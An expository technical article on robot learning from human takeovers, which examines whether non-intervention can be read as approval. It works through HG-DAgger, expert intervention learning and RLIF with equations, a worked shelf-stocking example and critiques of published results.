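# Treating non-intervention as approval when robots learn from human supervisors

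## What a robot's takeover log records and what it leaves out

In learning from interventions, a branch of robot learning, a person watches a robot run a learned policy, takes control when something looks wrong, and hands control back afterwards. The record of these sessions becomes training data for the next version of the policy. Much of that record covers time when the person did not intervene. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, logged about 200,000 steps of a simulated robot under human supervision, and the humans had control for only about 40,000 of them.

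Researchers disagree about what the steps where the operator did not take over show. Some treat them as approval, reasoning that the operator would have stepped in if the robot had done something unacceptable. This inference, called implicit approval, gives a learning method a lot of data without extra work from the operator, but it depends on facts about the operator that no robot records.

### Policies, states and actions

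A policy is the rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. Researchers usually describe its setting as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

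In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive around a rectangular indoor track. The state was the car's position, heading and velocity, and an action was one of 64 short motions from a fixed library. At every step, the controller scored all 64 motions with an action-value function, written Q(s,a) for action a in state s. It chose the motion with the lowest score, carried out the first piece of it and then repeated the process. Lower scores were better in this design, whereas in most reinforcement learning (training by reward), Q estimates the total future reward and the policy looks for the highest value.

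A robot seldom has access to the full state. Its cameras and joint sensors supply only an observation, which may omit whatever is going wrong. A step in the log also may not match a decision by the policy, because many current policies produce a chunk of several actions at once, and the robot carries out the first few before it takes a new observation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models and learning methods for robots, gives the example of a chunk of five commands, three of which the robot executes before observing again.

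### From demonstrations to takeovers

The simplest way to train a policy by imitation is behavior cloning, which fits the policy to the actions recorded while a person performs the task many times. It works close to the situations in the recordings. But a cloned policy makes small mistakes, and each one carries the robot into a situation the demonstrator never encountered. With no recorded actions to copy there, the policy makes larger mistakes. This mismatch between the recorded situations and the ones the robot encounters is called covariate shift. According to Spencer and colleagues, the number of demonstrations that behavior cloning needs grows with the square of the length of the run, so a run twice as long needs roughly four times as many.

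DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, reduces that growth to linear. The learner runs its own policy, an expert labels every state the learner visited with the right action, and the next policy trains on all the labels collected so far. In DAgger's general form, the robot executes either the expert's action or the learner's at each step, chosen at random with weighted odds.

People are poor at this job. A driver who turns the wheel and finds that the car responds only some of the time perceives a lag in the steering and starts to overcorrect, which spoils the labels. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, therefore gave the switch to the human. In their vehicle tests the expert took over by turning the steering wheel, kept sole control for as long as necessary, and returned it by pressing a button. They write the combined controller as

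$$\pi_i(x_t) = g(x_t)\,\pi_H(x_t) + \bigl(1 - g(x_t)\bigr)\,\pi_N(o_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the full state, $o_t$ the policy's observation of it, $\pi_H$ the human and $\pi_N$ the learner. The gate $g$ equals 1 when the human judges the state unsafe and 0 otherwise, so exactly one of the two is driving at any time. The human term takes the full state and the learner's term only an observation, because Kelly and colleagues assume that a person has channels of information the policy lacks.

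This arrangement is called human-gated supervision. The dispute over whether non-intervention means approval arises here because the operator could have intervened at any step and did not. In a robot-gated scheme, the robot requests help when its uncertainty or estimated risk is high, so a person who was never asked expresses nothing by not intervening.

### What goes into the log

Fuller takeover logs have one row per step, with the observation, the policy's proposed action, the operator's action if there was one, and a flag for who had control. Human-AI Co-pilot Optimization, a driving method that *A Survey on Intervention-based Learning* describes, stores similar rows, with the state, the agent's action, the human's action, a true-or-false takeover flag, and the next state.

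Takeover logs vary a good deal in what they record. LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics library, has a mode in which the operator presses one key to pause the policy and another to start or stop a correction (Hugging Face, *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)*). The software tags the human's frames as interventions and by default saves only those, though a separate option keeps the policy's frames too. A laboratory that uses the default therefore has no record of the periods when the operator didn't intervene. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies the case where the operator has only an emergency stop. A log of those stops shows that something was unacceptable, but not what the operator would have done instead.

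The control flag needs careful interpretation. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) codes a step as 1 when the policy acted and 2 when a human corrected it. The method later changes the code to 0, for "undesirable", on a fixed number of steps before each takeover. The 0 appears in the same column as the recorded codes, but it is an assumption about when the trouble began. A flag that names either the policy or the human also fails when they share control. *BlenDAgger* (2026), for example, mixes the human's correction with the policy's action, so a single motion can have two sources.

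*Physical AI* recommends that a log keep the autonomous, human and resumed segments apart, and that it store what triggered each takeover, what the policy proposed, what the robot did, and how the episode ended. An operator may step in to prevent a drop, to reposition an object or to finish the job, and each teaches a policy something different. Knowing the trigger would clarify a lot about the takeover but much less about the steps before it.

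When the operator doesn't intervene, the operator's field in the log is empty, and the log has no column for what the operator thought. Theories of intervention fill this gap by assuming a rule for when the operator will "take over" or "leave alone", but they disagree about its inputs. Kelly and colleagues use only the state. Pronovost and colleagues use the state and the robot's action, and make the rule a probability. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) also uses the action the human would have chosen, which the log lacks when the operator doesn't intervene. Teegavarapu and colleagues use a window of recent history. The log records only the rule's output, and a long run of "leave alone" is compatible with all four rules.

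### A hundred steps at a shelf

In an invented example, a robot arm stocks a shelf for 100 steps. The policy controls the arm from step 1 and makes its first error at step 50, when the gripper closes off-center. The operator takes over at step 81 and controls the arm until step 100, and the carton ends up where it belongs.

| Steps | Observation | Policy's action | Operator's action | In control | What happened (absent from the log) |
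|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | camera image, joint angles | motion command | empty | policy | The arm reaches for a carton |
| 50 | camera image, joint angles | motion command | empty | policy | The gripper closes off-center |
| 51–80 | camera image, joint angles | motion command | empty | policy | The carton tilts as the arm carries it |
| 81–100 | camera image, joint angles | command without effect, if the logger keeps it | motion command | operator | The operator regrips the carton and shelves it |

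The robot's bad grip occurs at step 50, but apart from the raw images and joint angles, row 50 of the log has the same form as row 49. The takeover flag doesn't change until step 81, 31 steps after the error. Anyone who treats the whole uninterrupted stretch as approval will label steps 50 to 80 acceptable. If the bad grip and what followed were unacceptable, those 31 labels are false approvals.

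Adding the final outcome to the log does not locate the error either, because the carton reached the shelf and the episode counts as a success. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) discusses a very similar case, in which a person rescues a slipping grasp, and warns that crediting the final success to the entire run can reinforce the action that needed correcting.

The step numbers also don't show how long the operator had. Thirty-one steps take about one second at 30 steps per second, the default rate of LeRobot's control loop, but more than fifteen seconds at two steps per second. A one-second delay could be little more than reaction time, but the longer delay would need another explanation.

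### Why an operator might not act

An operator who did not take over may have approved of what the arm was doing, perhaps because the grip looked sound. The operator may also have been indifferent. Spencer and colleagues designed their method for driving and manipulation because such tasks can be done in several ways and the user often does not care which one the robot picks. Or the operator may have seen that the grip was poor but tolerated it because it did not seem bad enough to justify the effort of a takeover.

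Supervisors may also wait to see whether the robot recovers, and Teegavarapu and colleagues have some evidence of this. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, and the researchers compared the moments of takeover with other moments. Relative to the best available action, the robot's action at a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times. Takeovers differed in that progress toward the goal had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. This was a pilot study, and I would not rely on it too heavily to show that people were deliberately waiting, since someone who notices a problem at once but reacts late leaves much the same record.

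The field is also empty when the operator wasn't paying attention. Human gating requires less alertness from the operator, as Spencer and colleagues note, but it still requires some, and an operator who was watching another robot at step 50 made no judgment about the grip. Even an attentive operator may not see the fault, for instance because the carton hides the gripper from the only camera. The equation above assumes for convenience that the human has the full state, which is false in that case.

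Finally, the operator may see the fault and object to it but be unable to act in time. Kelly and colleagues state in a footnote that their method does not suit domains where the human cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) states that many contact, balance and collision events happen too fast for a human to respond, and that a takeover interface offers little protection when the operator lacks information, training, physical access or time.

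Several of these reasons can apply within one stretch without intervention. The shelf operator might have missed the bad grip until step 60, watched the tilting carton until step 75 in the hope that it would settle, and spent the last five steps reaching for the controls. Approval, indifference and tolerance all imply that the operator judged the behavior and was willing to let it continue. An operator who is waiting has put off the judgment. One who wasn't looking, or couldn't see the gripper, made no judgment. One who reacted too slowly may have judged the behavior unacceptable from the start.

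### Four ways to use the empty rows

Learning methods treat steps without an intervention in one of four ways. Expert intervention learning, the method of Spencer and colleagues, counts the policy's steps as good enough except in a window just before a takeover. Takeover-penalty methods penalize only the takeovers. The version by Pronovost and colleagues gives a reward of −1 for a step with an intervention and 0 for every other step. Methods with an operator model treat non-intervention as evidence and weight it by how likely the operator would have been to intervene if the behavior had been bad. The remaining methods ignore non-intervention and learn from outcomes or from the human's corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), for example, stores whole successful runs but trains the policy only on action sequences supplied entirely by a human.

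## Reading non-intervention as a bound on acceptable behavior

In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) proposed expert intervention learning (EIL) for tasks where a robot only has to perform well enough that nobody needs to step in. Their 2021 journal article adds an appendix of proofs and another experiment.

EIL is motivated by the amount of supervision a robot needs to learn the best action in every state, since an expert has to provide an answer for each one. But someone supervising a small car may not care whether it passes slightly to the left or right of the center line. If the car only has to stay within what that person accepts, the learner doesn't need a full ranking of actions and can look for the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. Each takeover marks a point near that boundary, and the steps without a takeover lie on the acceptable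 side.

Under this reading, non-intervention limits how bad a step can have been but doesn't show how good it was. An awkward but harmless reach for a carton therefore gets the same label as a perfect one.

### The interaction model

Spencer and colleagues assume that the operator and the robot interact as follows:

1. The operator deems a region G of state-action pairs good enough.
2. While the robot is in G, the operator does not intervene, even if the robot picks actions the operator would not have chosen.
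3. As soon as the robot leaves G, the operator takes over and steers it back into G.

If the third rule holds, leaving G always triggers an immediate takeover, so a step without a takeover must have been in G. Implicit approval is then a valid deduction, and anyone who rejects it has to reject the rule or at least say when it fails.

Other researchers have used a similar model. In *ReIL* (2022), the supervisor has a set of acceptable state-action pairs and intervenes whenever the policy's action falls outside it. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the idea to whole runs. A person watches the policy, and the method labels a run unsafe if the person stops it and safe otherwise.

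A supervised run mixes states that the policy reached with states that the human reached. To separate them, EIL treats the moment of takeover as the end of the policy's run. The goal is then to find a policy π that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{(s,\pi(s)) \notin G\}\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^I_\pi}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{\pi(s) \neq \pi_E(s)\}\bigr]$$

Here $d_\pi$ is the distribution of states the policy reaches by itself, $d^I_\pi$ is the distribution of states the expert visits after taking over, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The first term is the share of time the policy spends outside G, and the second is how often its actions differ from the expert's corrections. The constant λ sets their relative weight.

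### Three labels

G can't be observed directly, so EIL estimates membership from the timing of the takeover. It labels a chosen final fraction $\alpha_L$ of the policy's part of the run "bad" and everything before it "good enough". All of the expert's steps count as corrections. If the expert needs a moment to get the robot out of trouble, EIL can also label the first fraction $\alpha_E$ of the expert's steps "bad".

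Each label then constrains the action-value function Q, which gives better actions lower scores. Q can be any differentiable function, from a weighted sum of features to a neural network. Spencer and colleagues set B, a fixed threshold on the score, to 0.

| Label | Constraint on the score |
|---|---|
| Good enough | Q(s,a) ≤ B |
| Bad | Q(s,a) > B |
| Correction | Q(s,a) < Q(s,a′) for every other action a′ |

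The first two constraints place a step on one side of the boundary, B. The third requires the expert's action to score lower than every alternative in the same state. A step can be both bad and a correction, because every action available in a bad state, including the expert's, can score above B.

In the invented shelf example, the gripper closed off-center at step 50 and the operator took over at step 81. With a window of 15 steps, EIL labels the run like this:

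| Steps | EIL's label | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1–65 | good enough | A sound reach, the off-center grip at step 50, and the carton starting to tilt |
| 66–80 | bad | The carton tilts as the arm carries it |
| 81–100 | correction | The operator regrips the carton and shelves it |

Reading the entire uninterrupted stretch as approval produced 31 false approvals, at steps 50 to 80. The window removes 15 of them. The remaining 16 include the bad grip itself, whose score is now constrained to be no higher than B.

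A 31-step window would have included the grip. But when the operator reacts quickly, a long window labels good behavior as bad. If the first fault had come at step 78, even the 15-step window would have labeled twelve good steps, 66 to 77, as bad.

The "good enough" label on step 50 does less harm than it might seem to, because it doesn't require an off-center grip to score lower than a centered one. The policy will still choose the centered grip if that grip scores lower. But nobody demonstrated a centered grip from the state at step 50, so its score there depends on how Q generalizes from other states, and nothing in the log would push the off-center grip's score above the boundary.

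Spencer and colleagues chose 15 steps for their small car because its controller plans 15 steps ahead, or about three meters. They reasoned that when the car reaches a bad state, it has usually been heading there for a whole planning horizon, which is much longer than the expert's reaction time. They add that a poorly chosen window degrades performance gradually toward that of HG-DAgger, which trains on the corrections alone. The reasoning about the planning horizon is specific to their car, because a robot arm can carry a badly gripped carton for much longer than its controller plans ahead.

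### Losses and training

Counting violated constraints would give a function that jumps from 0 to 1, which is hard to optimize. EIL replaces each count with a hinge loss, which is zero when the score is on the correct side and grows in proportion to the violation:

$$\ell_B = \begin{cases}\max(0,\,Q_\theta(s,a)-B) & \text{for a good-enough step}\\ \max(0,\,B-Q_\theta(s,a)) & \text{for a bad step}\end{cases}$$

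$$\ell_C = \sum_{a'} \max\bigl(0,\,Q_\theta(s,a)-Q_\theta(s,a')\bigr) \quad \text{for a correction}$$

The subscript θ stands for the adjustable parameters of Q. Spencer and colleagues call $\ell_B$ an implicit loss, because it depends on when the expert intervened, and $\ell_C$ an explicit loss, because it uses the actions the expert took. The total loss is the weighted sum $\ell = \ell_B + \lambda\,\ell_C$.

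Suppose B is 0 and λ is 1, and take three steps from the shelf run. At step 40, the policy's action is labeled "good enough" but scores 0.3, which is 0.3 too high, so the loss is 0.3. At step 70, the action is labeled "bad" but scores −0.2, which is 0.2 too low, so the loss is 0.2. At step 85, the operator's correction scores 0.1 and the two alternatives score 0.4 and −0.3. The correction should score lower than both, but it scores 0.4 higher than the second, so the loss is 0.4. The total loss is 0.9, and training adjusts θ to reduce it.

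The training loop has four steps:

1. The current policy runs under supervision until the operator takes over or the run ends. After a takeover, the operator's correction joins the record.
2. EIL divides the record into good-enough, bad and correction steps.
3. It adds these to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. It fits θ to the accumulated data, and the new policy begins the next round.

After N rounds, EIL keeps the policy that performs best on a validation set. On the car, λ = 1 worked well. A very large or very small λ would leave half of the feedback unused and slow learning.

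The hinge losses as printed allow a trivial solution. If Q equals B for every state and action, all three losses are zero, even though no bad step lies above the boundary and the expert's actions score no better than any others. When B = 0 and the score is a weighted sum of features, setting every weight to zero produces this solution. The usual remedy is a margin, which requires scores to clear the boundary by a fixed amount, but the published formulas have none.

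### What the regret theorem bounds

The states a policy visits depend on the policy, so changing θ also changes the data on which the loss should be measured. DAgger handles this by treating training as a repeated game, and Spencer and colleagues extend its analysis. In round i, running the current policy produces a loss function $\ell_i$, the expected loss over the states that policy visited. The learner then picks the next parameters.

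Let $\epsilon_N$ be the average loss over N rounds of the best single parameter setting, chosen in hindsight. The average regret $\gamma_N$ is how much worse the learner's actual sequence of choices did than that best setting. The theorem states that at least one of the N policies satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\pi_\theta}}\bigl[\ell(s,a,\theta)\bigr] \le \epsilon_N + \gamma_N$$

The bound holds because the best of the N policies, each measured on the states it visited itself, can't do worse than their average. By the definition of regret, that average equals $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$. Refitting to all past data, a strategy known as Follow-the-Leader, makes $\gamma_N$ shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N when the losses are strongly convex (curved upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount). As the number of rounds grows, the bound approaches $\epsilon_N$.

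The left-hand side concerns states the policy reaches when it is in control. Behavior cloning has no comparable guarantee because of covariate shift. The theorem also covers training with $\ell_B$ alone, so the approach works in principle when the operator has only an emergency stop.

The theorem shares some of its limits with DAgger. *Physical AI* notes that bounds of this type depend on the no-regret property and on a low loss being achievable, and that they do not guarantee performance with finite data. The hinge losses are convex if Q is linear in its parameters, but they are not strongly convex without an added term. The proof does not apply to neural networks, although the same update can still be run on them.

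The loss measures disagreement with the supplied labels, which is a more serious limit for implicit approval. Step 50 of the shelf run is labeled "good enough", so a policy that repeats the off-center grip can have zero loss at that step. More rounds of training don't help if the operator keeps reacting 31 steps late. The theorem would still hold in every round. It also holds for the flat score, which has $\epsilon_N = 0$ but rates every action equally. "Near-optimal" here means close to the lowest loss that the labels and the choice of Q allow.

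Even if the labels are correct, a robot that stays in G might not complete the task. Pronovost and colleagues object that methods based on avoiding takeovers rely on takeovers being informative enough to determine the desired behavior, and that in many practical settings they are not.

### Why corrections alone may not teach avoidance

HG-DAgger minimizes only $\ell_C$, which covers only states in which the expert was already in control. A policy can therefore match the expert's recoveries perfectly and still need the expert to intervene on every run. Spencer and colleagues prove this with a small decision problem.

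The robot starts in state $s_0$ and can go left or right. Going left leads to state $s_1$, where the expert always takes over and demonstrates going left again. Going right from $s_0$ never leads to a takeover. A policy specifies an action for each state, so there are four possible policies. Each bad step adds 1 to the bounds loss, and each failure to match the expert's correction adds 1 to the correction loss.

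| Action at $s_0$ | Action at $s_1$ | Bounds loss | Correction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 2 | 0 |
| left | right | 2 | 1 |
| right | left | 0 | 0 |
| right | right | 0 | 0 |

Three of the policies have the same correction loss, and one of them enters $s_1$ on every run. HG-DAgger does not rank the other two above it. Adding the bounds loss rules out both policies that start by going left.

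In the shelf example, a method that learns only from steps 81 to 100 gets good examples of how to rescue a tilted carton, but no direct instruction to center the gripper in the first place.

The counterexample gives the learner no initial demonstration. A single full run by the expert from $s_0$ would presumably include the turn to the right and break the tie. In the car experiments, every method started with one full example run. The construction proves that corrections alone cannot guarantee avoidance, but how often this matters on a robot has to be measured.

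### The small-car experiments

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on the one-tenth-scale car, training it separately on a straight hallway and a sharp right turn. Each round was a run of 50 to 70 steps, or 10 to 15 meters. The score was a weighted sum of five features: whether a candidate motion crossed the boundary, its curvature, its distance from the nearest obstacle, its distance from the reference path, and a constant. EIL can learn a lot from a few hundred samples because it has only five weights to fit.

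In simulation, the human was replaced by a program that took over whenever the policy's action scored above a threshold, $B_E$, on a hand-tuned score, $Q_E$, so the interaction model was true by construction. EIL had the lowest error of the four methods for a given number of samples, whether counting only expert samples or all samples. HG-DAgger did about as well as DAgger for the same number of total samples and needed fewer expert samples. HG-DAgger is essentially EIL without the bounds loss, so EIL's lower error is good evidence that labels from non-intervention speed up learning when those labels are right.

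On the real car, a person supervised the right turn and was told to intervene as consistently as possible to avoid collisions and prevent jerky steering. The learner could only choose from its library of motions, so the researchers matched each stretch of the supervisor's continuous steering to the motion with the closest path. The table gives the number of samples each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions. The last two columns describe the policy after 24 rounds of 70 steps.

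| Method | Expert samples | Total samples | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 |

Behavior cloning steered smoothly, but this matters little because it never learned to avoid collisions. The comparison between HG-DAgger and EIL is mixed. HG-DAgger became collision-free with 88 fewer expert samples and half the total driving, and its final policy kept slightly farther from obstacles. But that policy weaved, and its jerkiness was about 60 percent higher than EIL's. EIL's steering was close to the human driver's.

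Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to the training data. HG-DAgger trained mostly on recoveries, which are jerky because the human has to swerve away from a wall. EIL also trained on the smooth stretches before the takeovers, labeled good enough, and the swerves toward the wall, labeled bad. I find this explanation plausible, particularly since the supervisor intervened partly in response to jerkiness, but the experiment covers only one corner and the published table doesn't report the variation between repeated trials.

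Their conclusions are somewhat stronger than these numbers support. The 2021 article states that the real car corroborated the simulation result, but EIL needed the fewest samples in simulation, and HG-DAgger needed fewer than EIL on the real car. Spencer and colleagues' more modest 2020 conclusion from the same table, that learning only from recoveries can harm performance, fits the evidence better.

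### Changing the operator's threshold

Because the expert was simulated, the researchers could also vary how much it tolerated. They tried five values of the threshold $B_E$ from −1 to 1 and compared the policies after 200 time steps. An intermediate value gave the best results.

When the threshold is low, the expert interrupts constantly and the acceptable set shrinks. If the threshold falls far enough, the expert never gives up control and the method reduces to behavior cloning. The expert does more work, and the learner makes few mistakes of its own, so it sees few of the states it would learn from. When the threshold is high, the expert almost never steps in, so the learner receives neither corrections nor labels marking its behavior as bad, and it fails to learn.

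Implicit approval works poorly when the operator is very tolerant, because almost the entire log is then labeled "good enough." Even if every label is accurate by that operator's own standard, the labels carry little information because there are so few contrasting ones. EIL therefore depends on the operator being strict enough to interrupt fairly often, at least early in training.

### An inconsistent expert

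For the 2021 article, Spencer and colleagues added a test with a less reliable expert. They used a modified version of CarRacing, a simulated driving task, with three steering choices and no braking. The expert was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and its scores determined both when to take over and how to steer. The learner used the expert network's internal features as input and had only 27 parameters to fit.

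The network often gave very different scores to states that looked alike, so some bad states were labeled "good enough" and some good states "bad". No single parameter setting fit these labels best, and the trained policy depended heavily on the initial value of θ. EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first, but then both stopped improving.

The researchers take this to indicate how a novice human might affect training. The experiment does not show that false approvals were the cause, because HG-DAgger, which uses no labels from non-intervention, also plateaued. Erratic takeovers also change which corrections the learner receives, and the expert's steering may have been poor. In 2020 the group had planned a user study of less consistent people. The 2021 experiment tests inconsistency with a network instead of people.

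### What has to be true of the operator

EIL's labels are correct only under several conditions, most of which follow from the interaction model:

- The operator is attentive. Rule 3 requires a judgment at every step, and a step that nobody was watching still gets the label "good enough".
- The operator is prompt. The window absorbs a delay of up to $\alpha_L$, and anything longer turns into false approvals. In a simulated highway task with late takeovers, EIL's policy crashed or left the road on every run, as Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, report.
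- The operator is consistent, so that the same action in the same state always gets the same response. Ordinary drivers may not manage this. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, cite earlier recordings in which drivers intervened reliably in a few particular curves but not in other, similar ones. They decided against interactive imitation learning partly for this reason.
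- The operator is fully informed. G is a set of states and actions, so the operator has to perceive the state and recognize what the robot is doing in it. An off-center grip hidden behind the carton falls outside G without triggering anything.
- The acceptable set is fixed. EIL pools labels from every round, and if the operator becomes more lenient as the robot improves, early and late labels for the same behavior will conflict. The same happens when two operators have different standards. Spencer and colleagues left both cases, operators who adapt and operators who differ, to future work.

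## Penalizing takeovers and leaving everything else neutral

In the shelf example, EIL's 15-step window missed the bad grip by 16 steps. Reinforcement learning can avoid the need for a window. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) penalized the takeover, gave every other step a reward of zero, and used a standard learning algorithm to infer which earlier actions had led to the takeover.

RLIF is based on the premise that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who sees a collision coming may slam on the brakes, and a policy that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation. RLIF learns from when the operator intervenes and does not require good corrections, so in principle the policy can become better at the task than the operator.

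### How the penalty reaches earlier steps

A round of RLIF goes as follows:

1. The policy runs under supervision. The operator can take control at any step, keep it for a few steps and hand it back, several times in one run if necessary.
2. The step just before each takeover gets a reward of −1. All other steps get 0, including those under the operator's control.
3. All the steps join a store of experience from earlier rounds, which may begin with a few demonstrations.
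4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains on the whole store, and the new policy begins the next round.

The scheme penalizes only the start of a takeover, and *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes it the same way. A two-second correction and a twenty-second rescue therefore receive the same penalty.

The algorithm has to be off-policy, which means that it can learn from actions the current policy did not choose. Luo and colleagues used one called RLPD without modifying it. Like most such algorithms, it relies on temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the score of each action toward the reward it earned plus the discounted score of what comes next:

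$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the policy would take there, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Higher scores are better, unlike in EIL.

In the shelf example, the operator takes over at step 81, so step 80 gets −1. Suppose that γ is 0.95 and nothing else goes wrong afterwards. Step 79 earned no penalty of its own, but it led to step 80, so its score moves toward 0.95 × (−1) = −0.95. Step 78 moves toward −0.9025, and so on backwards. At step 70 the penalty is 10 steps ahead, and the score is

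$$-0.95^{10} \approx -0.599$$

The off-center grip at step 50 comes 30 steps before the penalty and scores about −0.215. EIL labeled that grip "good enough". RLIF also gives it an immediate reward of zero, but it still scores below a centered grip that leads to no takeover, which scores 0.

A good step can score below zero for a while because of a later mistake. If the policy always grips off-center, the harmless reach at step 49 scores −0.204, because a takeover always follows it. The score rises to about −0.102 once the policy centers the grip half the time and those runs go smoothly, and to 0 once it always centers the grip. The algorithm can only separate the effect of the reach from that of the grip by comparing runs that turn out differently, so it needs more experience than a method that labels steps directly.

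A slow operator weakens the signal but does not reverse it. Had the operator taken over at step 61, the bad grip would have scored −0.599 instead of −0.215. Both scores are negative, but one closer to 0 is easier to lose among a neural network's errors. Luo and colleagues used a discount of 0.99, which makes the penalty fade more slowly and would give the grip a score of −0.740 even with the later takeover.

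### Why zero is a form of approval

In RLIF, zero is the highest possible reward, so a policy that never triggers a takeover gets the highest possible return, which is also 0.

Luo and colleagues make this easier to see in their theoretical analysis, where they add 1 to every reward. An uninterrupted step now earns 1 and a takeover earns 0. Their analysis assumes runs that never end, so the change leaves the ranking of policies as it was. With γ at 0.95, a policy without takeovers collects

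$$1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.95} = 20$$

which is the maximum. The same logic applies when a driving system earns its reward by the distance between takeovers.

RLIF thus treats an action as approved when no takeovers follow it, whereas EIL treats individual steps outside the window as approved. Late takeovers produce false approvals in EIL, but in RLIF they mostly weaken the penalty. The serious problem for RLIF is bad behavior that never leads to a takeover, because it ties with excellent work for the top score. Pronovost and colleagues prove that avoiding takeovers can leave the task underspecified.

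The size of the tie depends on the operator's tolerance. An appendix to *RLIF* contains a proof that every policy that is optimal under a strict operator is also optimal under a more lenient one, so leniency can only enlarge the set of winners. (The lemma itself is worded the other way round.)

### What the guarantee assumes

Luo and colleagues bound how far the trained policy can fall short of the best possible one on the real task, even though the algorithm never sees the task's reward. Their simulated operator has two parts. An expert policy, $\pi^{exp}$, does the steering and may be poor. A reference policy, $\pi^{ref}$, supplies the values by which the operator judges the robot, and it may be much better. The theorem states that

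$$V^* - V^{\tilde\pi} \le \min\bigl\{V^* - V^{ref},\; V^* - V^{exp}\bigr\} + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where V is the expected discounted return on the real task, $V^*$ is the best achievable value and $\tilde\pi$ is the trained policy. The tolerance δ is how much worse than the operator's preferred action the robot's action has to be before a takeover becomes likely. The quantity ε measures how often the trained policy differs from the two policies inside the operator.

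Suppose that the reference policy falls 1 point short of the best return and the operator's own steering falls 5 points short. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.95, the last term is 0.4, so RLIF's bound is 1.4. The corresponding bound for DAgger doesn't include the reference policy, so it is 5.4. The theorem compares these two upper bounds. It shows that RLIF has the stronger guarantee, but DAgger could still do better on a particular task. Luo and colleagues' conclusion that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger therefore goes further than the theorem supports.

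A policy that minimizes takeovers must be within δ of the operator's standard in every state if four conditions hold. The operator must interrupt a bad action with a probability β above one half, and a good action with probability 1 − β. The values behind those decisions must come from the real task. Neither the expert policy nor the reference policy may be one that the operator would interrupt, and the learning algorithm must find a policy that maximizes the takeover reward. These conditions already assume a probabilistic form of implicit approval.

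### Results with simulated operators

The experiments used two kinds of simulated operator. The random one takes over at arbitrary times, so its timing contains no information about the robot's behavior. The value-based one follows the rule

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } Q^{ref}(s,\pi^{exp}(s)) > Q^{ref}(s,\pi(s)) + \delta\\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with β at about 0.95. In practice Luo and colleagues replaced the fixed gap δ with a relative one of about 3 percent.

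This operator is noisy, but it misses a given bad action only 5 percent of the time, so the chance that it lets five in a row pass is about 3 in 10 million. The person at the shelf let 31 bad actions pass.

The tasks involved a simulated hand that turns a pen, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. A score of 100 is a reference level of skill, which trained policies can exceed. The second column gives the skill of the policy that steered for the operator.

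| Task | Operator's skill | RLIF, value-based | RLIF, random | HG-DAgger | Behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 54 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |
| Walker | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 44 |
| Walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 44 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 65 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 65 |

RLIF trained a walker that scored 103 with a value-based operator whose own steering scored about 20. HG-DAgger, which copied that steering, scored 12. When the same operator intervened at random, RLIF scored only 19, which is good evidence that its high score depended on the timing of the interventions.

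The operator's judgment, however, was far better than its steering. In another test on the walker, Luo and colleagues kept the weak steering but trained the reference values on worse data. The policy scored 103 with a reference at the 110 level, 67 with one at 60, and 34 with one at 10. RLIF can perform the task better than the operator, but its results still depend heavily on the operator's judgment.

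RLIF also benefited from its starting data, which included 10 expert runs for the walker and 50 each for the pen and the hopper. The DAgger methods started from the same data, so the comparison is fair. But the score of 103 reflects the expert runs as well as a weak operator's takeovers, and the expert runs probably explain part of why RLIF scored 75 on the hopper with random takeovers by a weak operator.

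### Results with people

Luo and colleagues then had a person supervise a real robot arm through a 3D mouse. The person took control by touching the mouse and gave control back by letting go. In one task, the arm had to fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5-millimeter tolerance. In the other, it had to hook a piece of cloth and unfold it. Training began with five imperfect demonstrations. The peg policy succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds, which took about 20 minutes including resets. The cloth policy succeeded in 95 percent of trials after seven rounds.

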